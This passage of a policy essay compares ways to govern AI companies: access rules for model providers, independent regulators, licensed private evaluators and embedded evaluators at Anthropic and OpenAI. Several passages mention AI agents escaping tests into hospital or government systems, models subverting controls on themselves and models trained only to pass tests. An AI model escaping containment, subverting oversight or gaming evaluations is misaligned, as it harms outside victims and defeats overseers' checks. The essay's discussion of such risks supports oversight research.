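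Anthropic's explanation was about OpenAI and did not mention Claude Code, so the episode is stronger evidence that a provider can disable a startup than that Anthropic did so to protect its own coding agent. But the motive made little difference to Windsurf. Competition is meant to protect customers by letting them leave a supplier, but in this case the supplier was the one that withdrew. An open-weight model would have avoided the problem, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a startup already runs.

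Ownership can create the same conflict. By May 2026 SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Grok models, had signalled that it would probably buy Cursor, whose users could choose among many companies' models. Ramzanali and Wheeler expect that common ownership would give Cursor and xAI an incentive to favour each other.

### Rules on access

Ramzanali and Wheeler would treat model providers somewhat as American law came to treat railroads, telegraphs and telephones. A provider could not:

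- discriminate unjustly between customers in price, speed or quality of service;
- cut off a customer because it competes with the provider in another market;
- slow down competitors' applications while speeding up its own;
- use customers' data to copy their products.

They want Congress or state legislatures to enact these rules. In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act already bars large platforms from favouring their own products or discriminating over access, but the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

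Under these rules, Anthropic probably could not have cut Windsurf off for competing with Claude Code. It is less clear whether Anthropic would have had to keep serving Windsurf if OpenAI had bought it. A neutral railroad carries its competitors' freight, but a competitor can learn more from a model's answers than from shipping goods by rail. The July letter defends distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique, but accepts that some ways of extracting value from closed models are unlawful.

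Safety also complicates access rules. A provider that sells access to its model should keep the power to suspend customers who use it for cyberattacks, and the word "unjustly" allows this. But a provider could also invent a safety reason to cut off a competitor, and a court or agency would have to judge whether the reason was genuine. Enforcing access rules would therefore require some of the same technical expertise in government as regulating safety.

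These rules would also not produce another frontier developer. Ramzanali and Wheeler do not object to providers building applications, and their proposal would leave the three big suppliers in place but limit how they treat customers. Those limits would help the makers of medical and coding tools, but they would do much less about the oligopoly Lonsdale describes, because the suppliers would keep their size, expertise and lobbyists.

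### What government would still do

Both schools see a role for government. Perault wants it to enforce existing laws on fraud, unfair trade practices, civil rights and antitrust, with technical training for prosecutors and better information sharing between agencies. In his view, new laws should address a risk supported by evidence, and their benefits should exceed their costs and any harm to competition. The signatories of the July letter ask for government help with computing power, datasets and evaluation tools. Gomez wants standards to be based on scientific evidence and more companies to have a say in them.

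Both schools support antitrust enforcement, but they disagree about takeovers. Andreessen and Horowitz complain that regulators punitively stop big companies from buying startups. The antitrust school sees purchases like that of Cursor as a way for large companies to extend their control. Venture investors often make their money when a startup is sold, so a policy that keeps startups independent can cost them a profit.

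Neither Perault's approach nor Ramzanali and Wheeler's includes a power to stop a dangerous model before its release. Perault's would act mainly after somebody had broken the law, and Ramzanali and Wheeler's access rules would guarantee customers fair treatment whether or not the model was dangerous.

### Commercial interests on this side

Advocates of competition also lobby. Andreessen and Horowitz promised in 2024 to support politicians who help startups and oppose those who don't, regardless of party. *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that their venture capital firm wants government to leave AI alone simply because it owns stakes in AI startups. The firm's joint statement with Microsoft shows that advocates of "little tech" can ally with large companies when their interests coincide.

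Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) describes the July letter as an effort to head off government restrictions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, so limits on open models threatened their business or their suppliers more than they threatened the absent companies. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI mostly sell closed models. They gave up little by signing, because the letter does not require anyone to publish weights.

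Cohere signed as well. McLauchlan (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, quotes Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst, who wrote that without control by users AI would be "just another piece of tech oligarchy control". Cohere has published the weights of its most powerful model, which is a stronger sign of commitment than a signature. But it earns most of its money by selling a separate product to businesses, so giving the model away may help it sell that product.

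### Claims that evidence could settle

Several of this side's claims are about facts, and each would need a different kind of evidence:

- Safety rules keep startups out. This requires the actual costs of compliance and the number of startups that each law covers.
- Competition makes developers more careful. The opposite claim, that rivals race and cut corners, is equally empirical.
- Open weights help defenders more than attackers. The test is how quickly people find and repair flaws compared with how quickly others exploit them.
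- Existing law covers most harms from AI. Cases in which a court found no liable party would count against this.
- Model providers often disadvantage the startups that depend on them. Windsurf is one case, and nobody can infer a rate from it.
- The large companies exaggerate dangers to gain control of the market. Evidence would have to come from what they did and wrote in private, since a sincere warning and a cynical one can use the same words.

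Frosst's objection to oligarchy and Gomez's demand for a wider say in the rules are partly claims about who ought to hold power, so someone could accept that Anthropic's safety rules would work perfectly and still object to Anthropic writing them.

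## The case for public regulation designed independently of the industry

Supporters of independent public regulation object that company proposals and competition both leave the level of safety to the people who make, sell or buy AI, although many of the people at risk do none of these things. They think elected governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, write the rules, and enforce them with staff and money that the industry does not control. Companies could still give evidence but would not draft the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, and also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

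### Costs that fall on outsiders

An external cost falls on somebody who had no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose a developer can spend $30 million on containment that reliably keeps its agents inside a test. Without that containment, there is a 10% chance that the agents break into hospital computers, which would cost the hospitals $1 billion and the developer $50 million. The expected loss is then $100 million for the hospitals and $5 million for the developer. The containment is worthwhile overall because it avoids a total expected loss of $105 million, but the developer would spend $30 million to save itself only $5 million.

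The hospitals are unlikely to pay the developer to be careful, though in theory they could. No hospital knows in advance that it will be a target, most have no dealings with the developer, and each would prefer the others to pay. The incidents of summer 2026 had victims of this kind. MacCarthy and Beier list government websites in Australia and the United States alongside Hugging Face. They also cite a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of experiments that went wrong, though many of these may have harmed nobody outside the companies.

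A common rule would stop a careless developer from undercutting a careful one, as the companies argue. But if every developer faces the figures in this example, all of them prefer to skip the containment, and they would have no reason to require it in a rule they drafted together. Liability would make a developer take the hospitals' losses into account, as long as it could afford to compensate them and they could prove who was responsible.

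External costs justify some intervention, but a regulator that demanded $200 million of containment in this example would waste money. It also matters who has to comply. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets a minimum safety standard, a developer that builds a general-purpose model, and specialist firms that adapt the model to particular uses. A weak standard that binds only the specialists can backfire. Suitable standards for both the developer and the specialists can leave them all better off than no regulation, because each is committed to a level of safety. This counts somewhat against Perault's advice to regulate use and leave development alone. However, the model reduces AI to two qualities, safety and performance, and assumes strict penalties, so it shows that these outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

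### Catastrophic risk and present harms

One group of supporters worries mainly about catastrophe. It includes Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks; Encode, a student-founded advocacy group; and Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly. Bengio and Encode both backed SB 1047. People in this group fear that a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control, and they think the first such disaster would be too harmful for society to wait and learn from it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls for regulation that is "proactive, not reactive". Like the companies, it argues that voluntary restraint leaves less scrupulous developers free to cut corners.

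The other group is accountability scholars, who study the harm that AI systems and their makers already do, such as discrimination, invasions of privacy and the concentration of corporate power. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, urge policymakers to treat the industry's influence over government as an emergency. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* criticises the testing agreements that the US government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It describes them as a sign that the companies had persuaded the government to let industry expertise lead, and contrasts them with the industry's fight against SB 1047, which covered only a narrow class of models.

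The groups disagree most about warnings of catastrophe. Bengio sees the warnings as a reason to regulate. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, sees them as misdirection when they come from chief executives, and objects that Altman and Amodei talk as if they were passive witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent. Birhane and her co-authors count both hyping a technology and playing down its risks as methods of capture, so a company could be accused whichever way it spoke. Only evidence about the danger itself can show which accusation is fair. Even a true warning can draw attention away from other harms.

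This disagreement affects what a law would contain. A law that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only disasters that kill many people, does nothing for someone wrongly refused a welfare payment by a smaller system, and a ban on discrimination would not keep a frontier model contained. One agency could enforce both laws, but it would have to divide its engineers between them. Some campaigners want both. *Our priorities*, the programme of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks for whistleblower protection at frontier developers and lists algorithmic bias among the current harms that government is failing to address.

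The groups also differ over how closely a regulator should work with companies. Officials who want to catch a dangerous model before its release need early access to it, and the quickest way to get that is to cooperate with the developer. Accountability scholars fear that such cooperation leads an agency to adopt the industry's point of view.

### Safety research as an argument against binding rules

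Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety work to keep binding law away. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between two ways of reducing the burden of a law: avoiding it and changing it. Lobbying is the usual way to change a law, but they argue that technical tools can also change it. Their clearest example is evaluating models for dangerous capabilities.

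The argument is that companies describe the evaluations in their safety frameworks as rigorous, which makes the frameworks look like adequate oversight. When a legislature proposes binding rules, the companies say the science of evaluation is too young to support them. Governments and universities then work to improve the science, often with the companies' money, which gives the voluntary system more authority. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a larger fire cannot cross it.

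Proponents of independent regulation cite Amodei's 2024 letter on SB 1047, in which he called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A year earlier, OpenAI had told the US government that it should help to develop evaluation practices. In Europe, Google similarly argued that giving priority to privacy-protecting technology would make it hard to give regulators direct access to datasets.

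Yew and Judge still want technical experts to assess what companies say, and they do not claim that the tools protect nobody. Their argument also does not show that Amodei was insincere, since the science of evaluation was young in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have since asked for binding rules, which the theory does not obviously predict, although rules built around evaluations would keep the companies' preferred tool at the centre of regulation. A legislator who hears that it is too early to regulate can ask what evidence would justify regulation, and a company with an honest objection should be able to answer.

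### Keeping the regulator's staff and money independent

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, along with independent funding, stricter ethics and transparency rules, and procedural safeguards. Expertise comes first because an agency without engineers has to accept a company's account of its own tests. An example from drug regulation is Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who received an application to sell thalidomide in 1960. She found the safety data inadequate and withheld approval despite repeated pressure from the company. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in other countries. Kelsey knew less about thalidomide than the company did, but she had the expertise to recognize what evidence was missing and the power to delay approval until she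 received it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on its behalf. Boeing did not fully explain to the agency how new flight-control software could push the plane's nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Delegation was only one of several causes. It had saved the agency from paying for a much larger staff, but it also left fewer independent engineers who could notice what Boeing had omitted. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020.

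An agency can also lose its independence through its budget, because officials who need a company's goodwill to pay next year's salaries have a reason to avoid conflict with it. The industry can still fund its regulator if it does not control the amount. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget in fees from the companies it licenses, but Congress sets that budget, and a reactor owner cannot withhold its fee after a bad inspection. The FDA is less protected because it negotiates with drug companies, which have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992. Every five years they negotiate over the programme, including targets for the speed of reviews. The fees pay for more reviewers, but the negotiations give the industry a regular chance to bargain over how those reviewers work. For an AI regulator, a compulsory levy set by a fixed formula would be safer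 than donations or a negotiated fee.

Limits on moving between agency and industry address a different temptation. An inspector who hopes to join Anthropic next year may go easy on the company this year. A waiting period weakens this incentive by delaying the reward, but it also makes the agency a less attractive employer, and a strict ban could exclude most of the people who understand frontier models. Narrower rules have smaller drawbacks. An agency can bar new staff from cases that involve a former employer, and bar departing staff from lobbying it for a few years. Someone must still check for conflicts of interest, and one expert whom Wei and his co-authors interviewed said that government ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to do this well.

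Birhane and colleagues draw the broader lesson from tobacco control that public and private interests should be kept separate. The US Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, so a strict safety decision could set back its promotion work. Congress split the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government that wants its AI companies to win a race with China faces the same conflict if it has one office both promote and regulate AI.

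### Who gets a hearing

A regulator with good staff can still hear mainly from industry. Birhane and her co-authors therefore recommend binding rules on contacts between government and industry. If officials must promptly publish whom they met and what drafts they received, critics can answer a misleading claim before it reaches the final rule. Disclosure works only if somebody reads the record and has time to respond. Most of the experts in Wei's study doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence.

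Funded seats for public-interest groups are meant to supply those readers. A frontier developer can pay a team to follow a rule for two years, while a patients' association may not be able to spare anyone for a week. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what such groups could add. It uses language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

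This finding weakens the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material through public comments. It does not show that regulators give better-documented comments more weight, and earlier research cited by Tran and colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Ordinary people also barely appear in the sample, because the study excluded 10,452 submissions for being too short, about 80% of them written by individuals. A seat on an advisory body would involve outside groups while officials are still drafting. The seat needs public money, or the companies may fund the groups that are supposed to contradict them. It also takes time, which is a real drawback when models change every few months.

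Mandatory review dates help address outdated rules. A statute can require the agency to re-examine its compute threshold every two years, publish the evidence and explain why it kept or changed the number. Without a deadline, a company that benefits from an outdated threshold only has to keep the agency from acting. If the rule expires unless the legislature renews it, however, opponents can end it by delaying renewal. Keeping the rule in force during the review removes that advantage.

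Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a government already close to the industry is unlikely to adopt these safeguards. They look to public campaigns, litigation and organised labour to put pressure on it. Disasters have often created such pressure too. Thalidomide led Congress to strengthen drug law in 1962, although Kelsey had kept the drug off the American market. People who fear an AI catastrophe have a particular reason not to wait for a disaster to prompt regulation.

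### Whether governments have the expertise

The main objection is that governments cannot design AI regulation independently because the people who understand frontier models earn far more at the companies that build them. A regulator that doesn't understand the technology might impose useless tests or, more likely, depend on the companies it is supposed to supervise.

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests the most powerful models before release and makes its own measurements. It found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber capabilities of closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Policymakers need such figures, and both open-weight developers and their closed rivals have a stake in the results.

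The cost is also modest for a government, so pay is an obstacle it can remove if it chooses. In October 2026 the UK announced another £120 million for the institute, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News. If all of it went on specialists costing £300,000 a year each, it would employ 100 of them for four years.

The institute's independence is less secure than its competence. It is not a regulator, and it depends on developers' cooperation for early access to their models. Yew and Judge point out that the institute, citing security and intellectual property, often does not publish its results or reveal whether companies acted on them. They worry that its role could shift from making AI safe to reassuring the public. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, one of the developers whose models it might have to criticise. The funding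 of a new national biosecurity laboratory raises a similar concern. The government is putting in £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The laboratory will not regulate either company, but this arrangement would be a poor model for a regulator.

The American record gives the objection more support. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has relied on industry for help with testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test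 meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Scale AI, which published the test, sells services to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. Outsiders can examine a published test for bias, but an agency that could not write the test may also struggle to find its faults.

A regulator that is independent of companies may still be influenced by politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that in August the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it. An office that reports privately and works under an unpublished framework could be lenient or vindictive without the public finding out.

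Comparing the two countries suggests that political support explains more than any general inability of governments to hire experts. In June the science committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill to put the American centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. To protect the centre's judgement, Congress would also have to give its director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its findings.

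## The case for private evaluators supervised by the state

A government that can't hire enough engineers to inspect frontier developers could license private evaluators to do it. Elected officials would decide how safe a model has to be, the evaluators would work out how to test it, and the state would check the evaluators. Supporters of this compromise accept that most of the expertise is in private hands, but they do not want developers to evaluate their own models.

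### Regulatory markets

Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, present the fullest version of this case in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures cannot quickly turn a broad aim, such as preventing discrimination, into technical requirements, so governments leave the details to industry standards bodies. Engineers at these bodies then make choices about values that nobody elected them to make. For example, a 2021 international document on bias in AI offers statistical measures for a question that courts usually settle by weighing evidence and past cases.

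Their remedy is to make companies buy regulation from a private regulator that the government has licensed. They work this through for the danger that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon:

1. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company.
2. A group of experts at the licensing agency defines the goal. Evaluators must be able to give high confidence that the best available attacks would not make a model more useful to terrorists seeking listed toxins.
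3. Red-teaming companies apply, and the experts license several whose methods meet the goal.
4. Each developer chooses one of them, pays it, and may later switch to another.
5. The agency keeps checking the licensed companies' results and suspends or revokes the licence of any that fall short.

Evaluators would compete on price and convenience. In theory they could not compete by being lax, because the licence would set a minimum standard they all had to meet. Hadfield and Clark think public agencies are bad at inventing tests, and they hope the prospect of profit will draw investors and engineers into building better ones.

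They also expect the state's job to become easier, since it might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This advantage disappears at the frontier, where there could be more evaluators than developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competing regulators would struggle in a market with only two or three companies to regulate. An evaluator with only five possible clients would also find it risky to offend one.

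### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* borrows heavily from regulatory markets but makes them voluntary. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own published standards for safety and security. A developer could seek certification from one of them and would then undergo annual audits. In exchange, nobody could sue the developer in tort (the law of compensation for injury and damage) over harm users caused by misusing its model.

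Ball wants this protection because judges and juries with no expertise in AI would otherwise set the first safety standards, in whatever order accidents reached court. Ball compares a developer of general-purpose AI to a phone company, which the victim of a telephone fraud cannot sue. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model can also help the fraudster write the script.

The protection would lapse if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. The victims of an attack like the one on Hugging Face could still sue, because no customer caused it. But if a criminal used a certified model to steal someone's savings, the victim could usually sue only the criminal, who may have no money or be impossible to find. Ball suggests that legislators could soften this by capping the protection, for example at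 $500 million of property damage.

The commission could deter developers from choosing the most lenient certifier by revoking that certifier's licence, which would immediately end protection for every developer it had certified. Suppose that a lenient certifier saves a developer $20 million a year and that losing protection would cost it $400 million. The developer would do better with the lenient certifier unless the chance of revocation were above 5% a year.

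The commission therefore has to make revocation a credible threat, which is difficult if one certifier covers most frontier developers, because revocation would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. American prosecutors faced a similar problem in 2005 with the accounting firm KPMG, which had sold illegal tax shelters, and they settled. Arthur Andersen had collapsed after a prosecution three years earlier, and an indictment of KPMG might have cut the number of big accounting firms from four to three.

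### Who licenses, chooses and pays under the bills

Lawmakers have since taken up parts of these designs. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from that draft, followed in July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Fathom (2026), an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his framework, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal plan yet for independent verification.

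Illinois has enacted compulsory audits, and Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill, which leaked in October. The designs differ mainly in who decides whether an evaluator is fit for the job.

| | Who is checked | Who approves the evaluator | A sanction on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Every developer that the government covers | Government, by licence | Fines from the private regulator |
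| Ball's framework | Developers that opt in | Government commission, by licence | Loss of protection from lawsuits |
| FRONTIER Act (June draft) | Large frontier developers | Federal government, by licence | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Illinois law | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | Nobody; there is no licensing system | Fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
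| Anthropic's leaked draft | Frontier developers | Evaluators certify themselves | Court order blocking a model |

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft gives a large developer one year to hire a licensed evaluator and requires a new audit every six months after that. The evaluator would check whether the developer had obeyed the law and whether its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. The second check matters because a developer could fully comply with a weak safety framework. The developer would have to hand over unredacted documents, though it could impose reasonable limits to protect trade secrets. The evaluator would have to report any serious weaknesses and the limits of the audit.

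Developers would choose and pay their evaluators, and a publicly funded federal centre would set standards and oversee them. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, puts the centre's proposed funding at $100 million a year. The centre could order extra audits, for instance after a serious incident or to check an earlier finding, but it could not veto a release, however bad the findings were.

Anthropic's draft would also require outside evaluation, but would not require the evaluators to hold licences or meet standards. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department could never set such standards later. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the evaluator's opinion, but Anthropic's June Framework could let the agency itself act on such an opinion.

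The missing licence is also hard to reconcile with the case for regulatory markets that Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, helped to make. Those markets depend on the government being able to revoke a lax evaluator's licence, which it cannot do if evaluators certify themselves.

### Do paid evaluators compete to be lenient?

Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, who expects auditors under Anthropic's draft to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Even an honest evaluator has a reason to give the client the benefit of the doubt, because a developer that dislikes the findings can hire a different evaluator next time.

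The credit-rating agencies that Gomez cited were also paid by the firms they graded, and they show how badly this arrangement can fail. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day and later downgraded 83% of them, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Hadfield and Clark treat the agencies as a warning against leaving evaluators unsupervised, since the government did not formally oversee the agencies and the law shielded them from liability. The June draft would add supervision but give licensed evaluators some of the same protection from liability. Few organisations would certify a frontier model if one error could bankrupt them, but the protection removes an incentive to be careful, so the licensing agency would have to do more to ensure that evaluators are.

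In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, took market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. This is a problem for Ball and for Hadfield and Clark, who all count on competition between evaluators to improve evaluations.

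The best direct test of a remedy comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The state certified the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories. They left about half under the old system and randomly placed the other 233 under a new one with four changes:

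- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the factory.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of sites and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers' measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

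Some auditors in Gujarat worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so a lack of skill was not the main cause of the earlier misreporting. State certification had not prevented it. A licensing requirement like the FRONTIER Act's may be necessary, but the Gujarat results give little reason to think it would be enough while developers still choose and pay their evaluators.

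The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Legislators could copy the whole package fairly cheaply, with a levy on developers, a public fund that pays the evaluators, and random assignment of evaluators, which Anthropic's June Framework already suggests. Winning political support would be harder. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to rate new securities, but the final law required a study first, and the board was never created.

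Repeating the measurements may be the hardest part to copy. Two engineers can sample the same chimney and compare numbers, but AI has no equivalent instrument for many of the dangers that matter most. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Training may only teach a model to do well on the tests. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) likewise calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what their makers intend. This uncertainty can make a lenient evaluator hard to detect, and can make an honest one seem lenient or harsh by accident.

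### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators used to mainly test finished models shortly before release, which was too late to catch the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many dangers also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model, and that evaluators cannot see these procedures by testing the model alone. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

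In October, Anthropic began giving six staff of the nonprofit METR equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them, but the company can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, with narrower access and publication rights than METR. It states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

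METR published the first results on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's August report that dealt with AI systems doing AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A captured evaluator could easily have avoided that disagreement, so METR's decision to publish it is modest evidence that METR can contradict its host.

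The redactions were much heavier in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. It had also kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

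Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to rivals. But the redactions leave outsiders with little to check. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be useful. The engineers in Gujarat could return to the chimney, but another research group cannot re-examine evidence it has never seen. A regulator with its own access could re-examine it without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors.

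Such redactions are not inevitable. In a pilot in early 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. However, the pilot covered a different subject, and research methods may be more commercially sensitive than safety failures.

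OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined task. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays under the terms in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

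Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

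The same freedom allows a company to dismiss its evaluators. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Like Sacks, Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of these staff.

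A statute could fix the problem of revocable access more easily than that of social ties, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them know each other. Under the June draft, a large developer that shut out its licensed evaluator would break the law, but it could still replace that evaluator with another before the next audit.

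## How AI companies influence policy

AI companies can shape policy long before an evaluator inspects a model. They suggest which problems need laws, meet with the people drafting those laws, hire some of them, and help elect others. Researchers have started to count these activities, but it is harder to determine whether they change policy.

### What policy experts see

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The experts were congressional staff, academics, and people from a philanthropic foundation, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

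| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
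| Status | Officials' deference to famous executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing policymakers through news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money for campaigns, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

Companies can set the policy agenda without asking officials for favours. Experts described companies telling officials that regulation would make America lose an "AI arms race" with China, and publishing voluntary safety practices that then became the starting point for legislation. One former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", where they can produce more statistics than anybody else. The debate then shifts from how much risk the public should bear to test scores, a subject few outside groups can debate. Anthropic and OpenAI also set the agenda in this sense when they published their proposals in 2026, whether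 or not those proposals are good.

Most of the experts interviewed worried about weak rules or none, but only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One of the three thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured by industry.

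These are opinions from a small group that the researchers chose partly through their own contacts, and the table of channels may have prompted some answers. The interviews also date from early 2024, when four experts named donations. More would surely name them after the 2026 elections.

### What news reports show

Birhane and colleagues searched news reports for signs of industry influence on AI policy. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss press reports, and the team listed 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences and exaggerating what a technology can do. The team then applied the list to 100 articles, 25 from its own collection and 75 Reuters stories from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people coded each article separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

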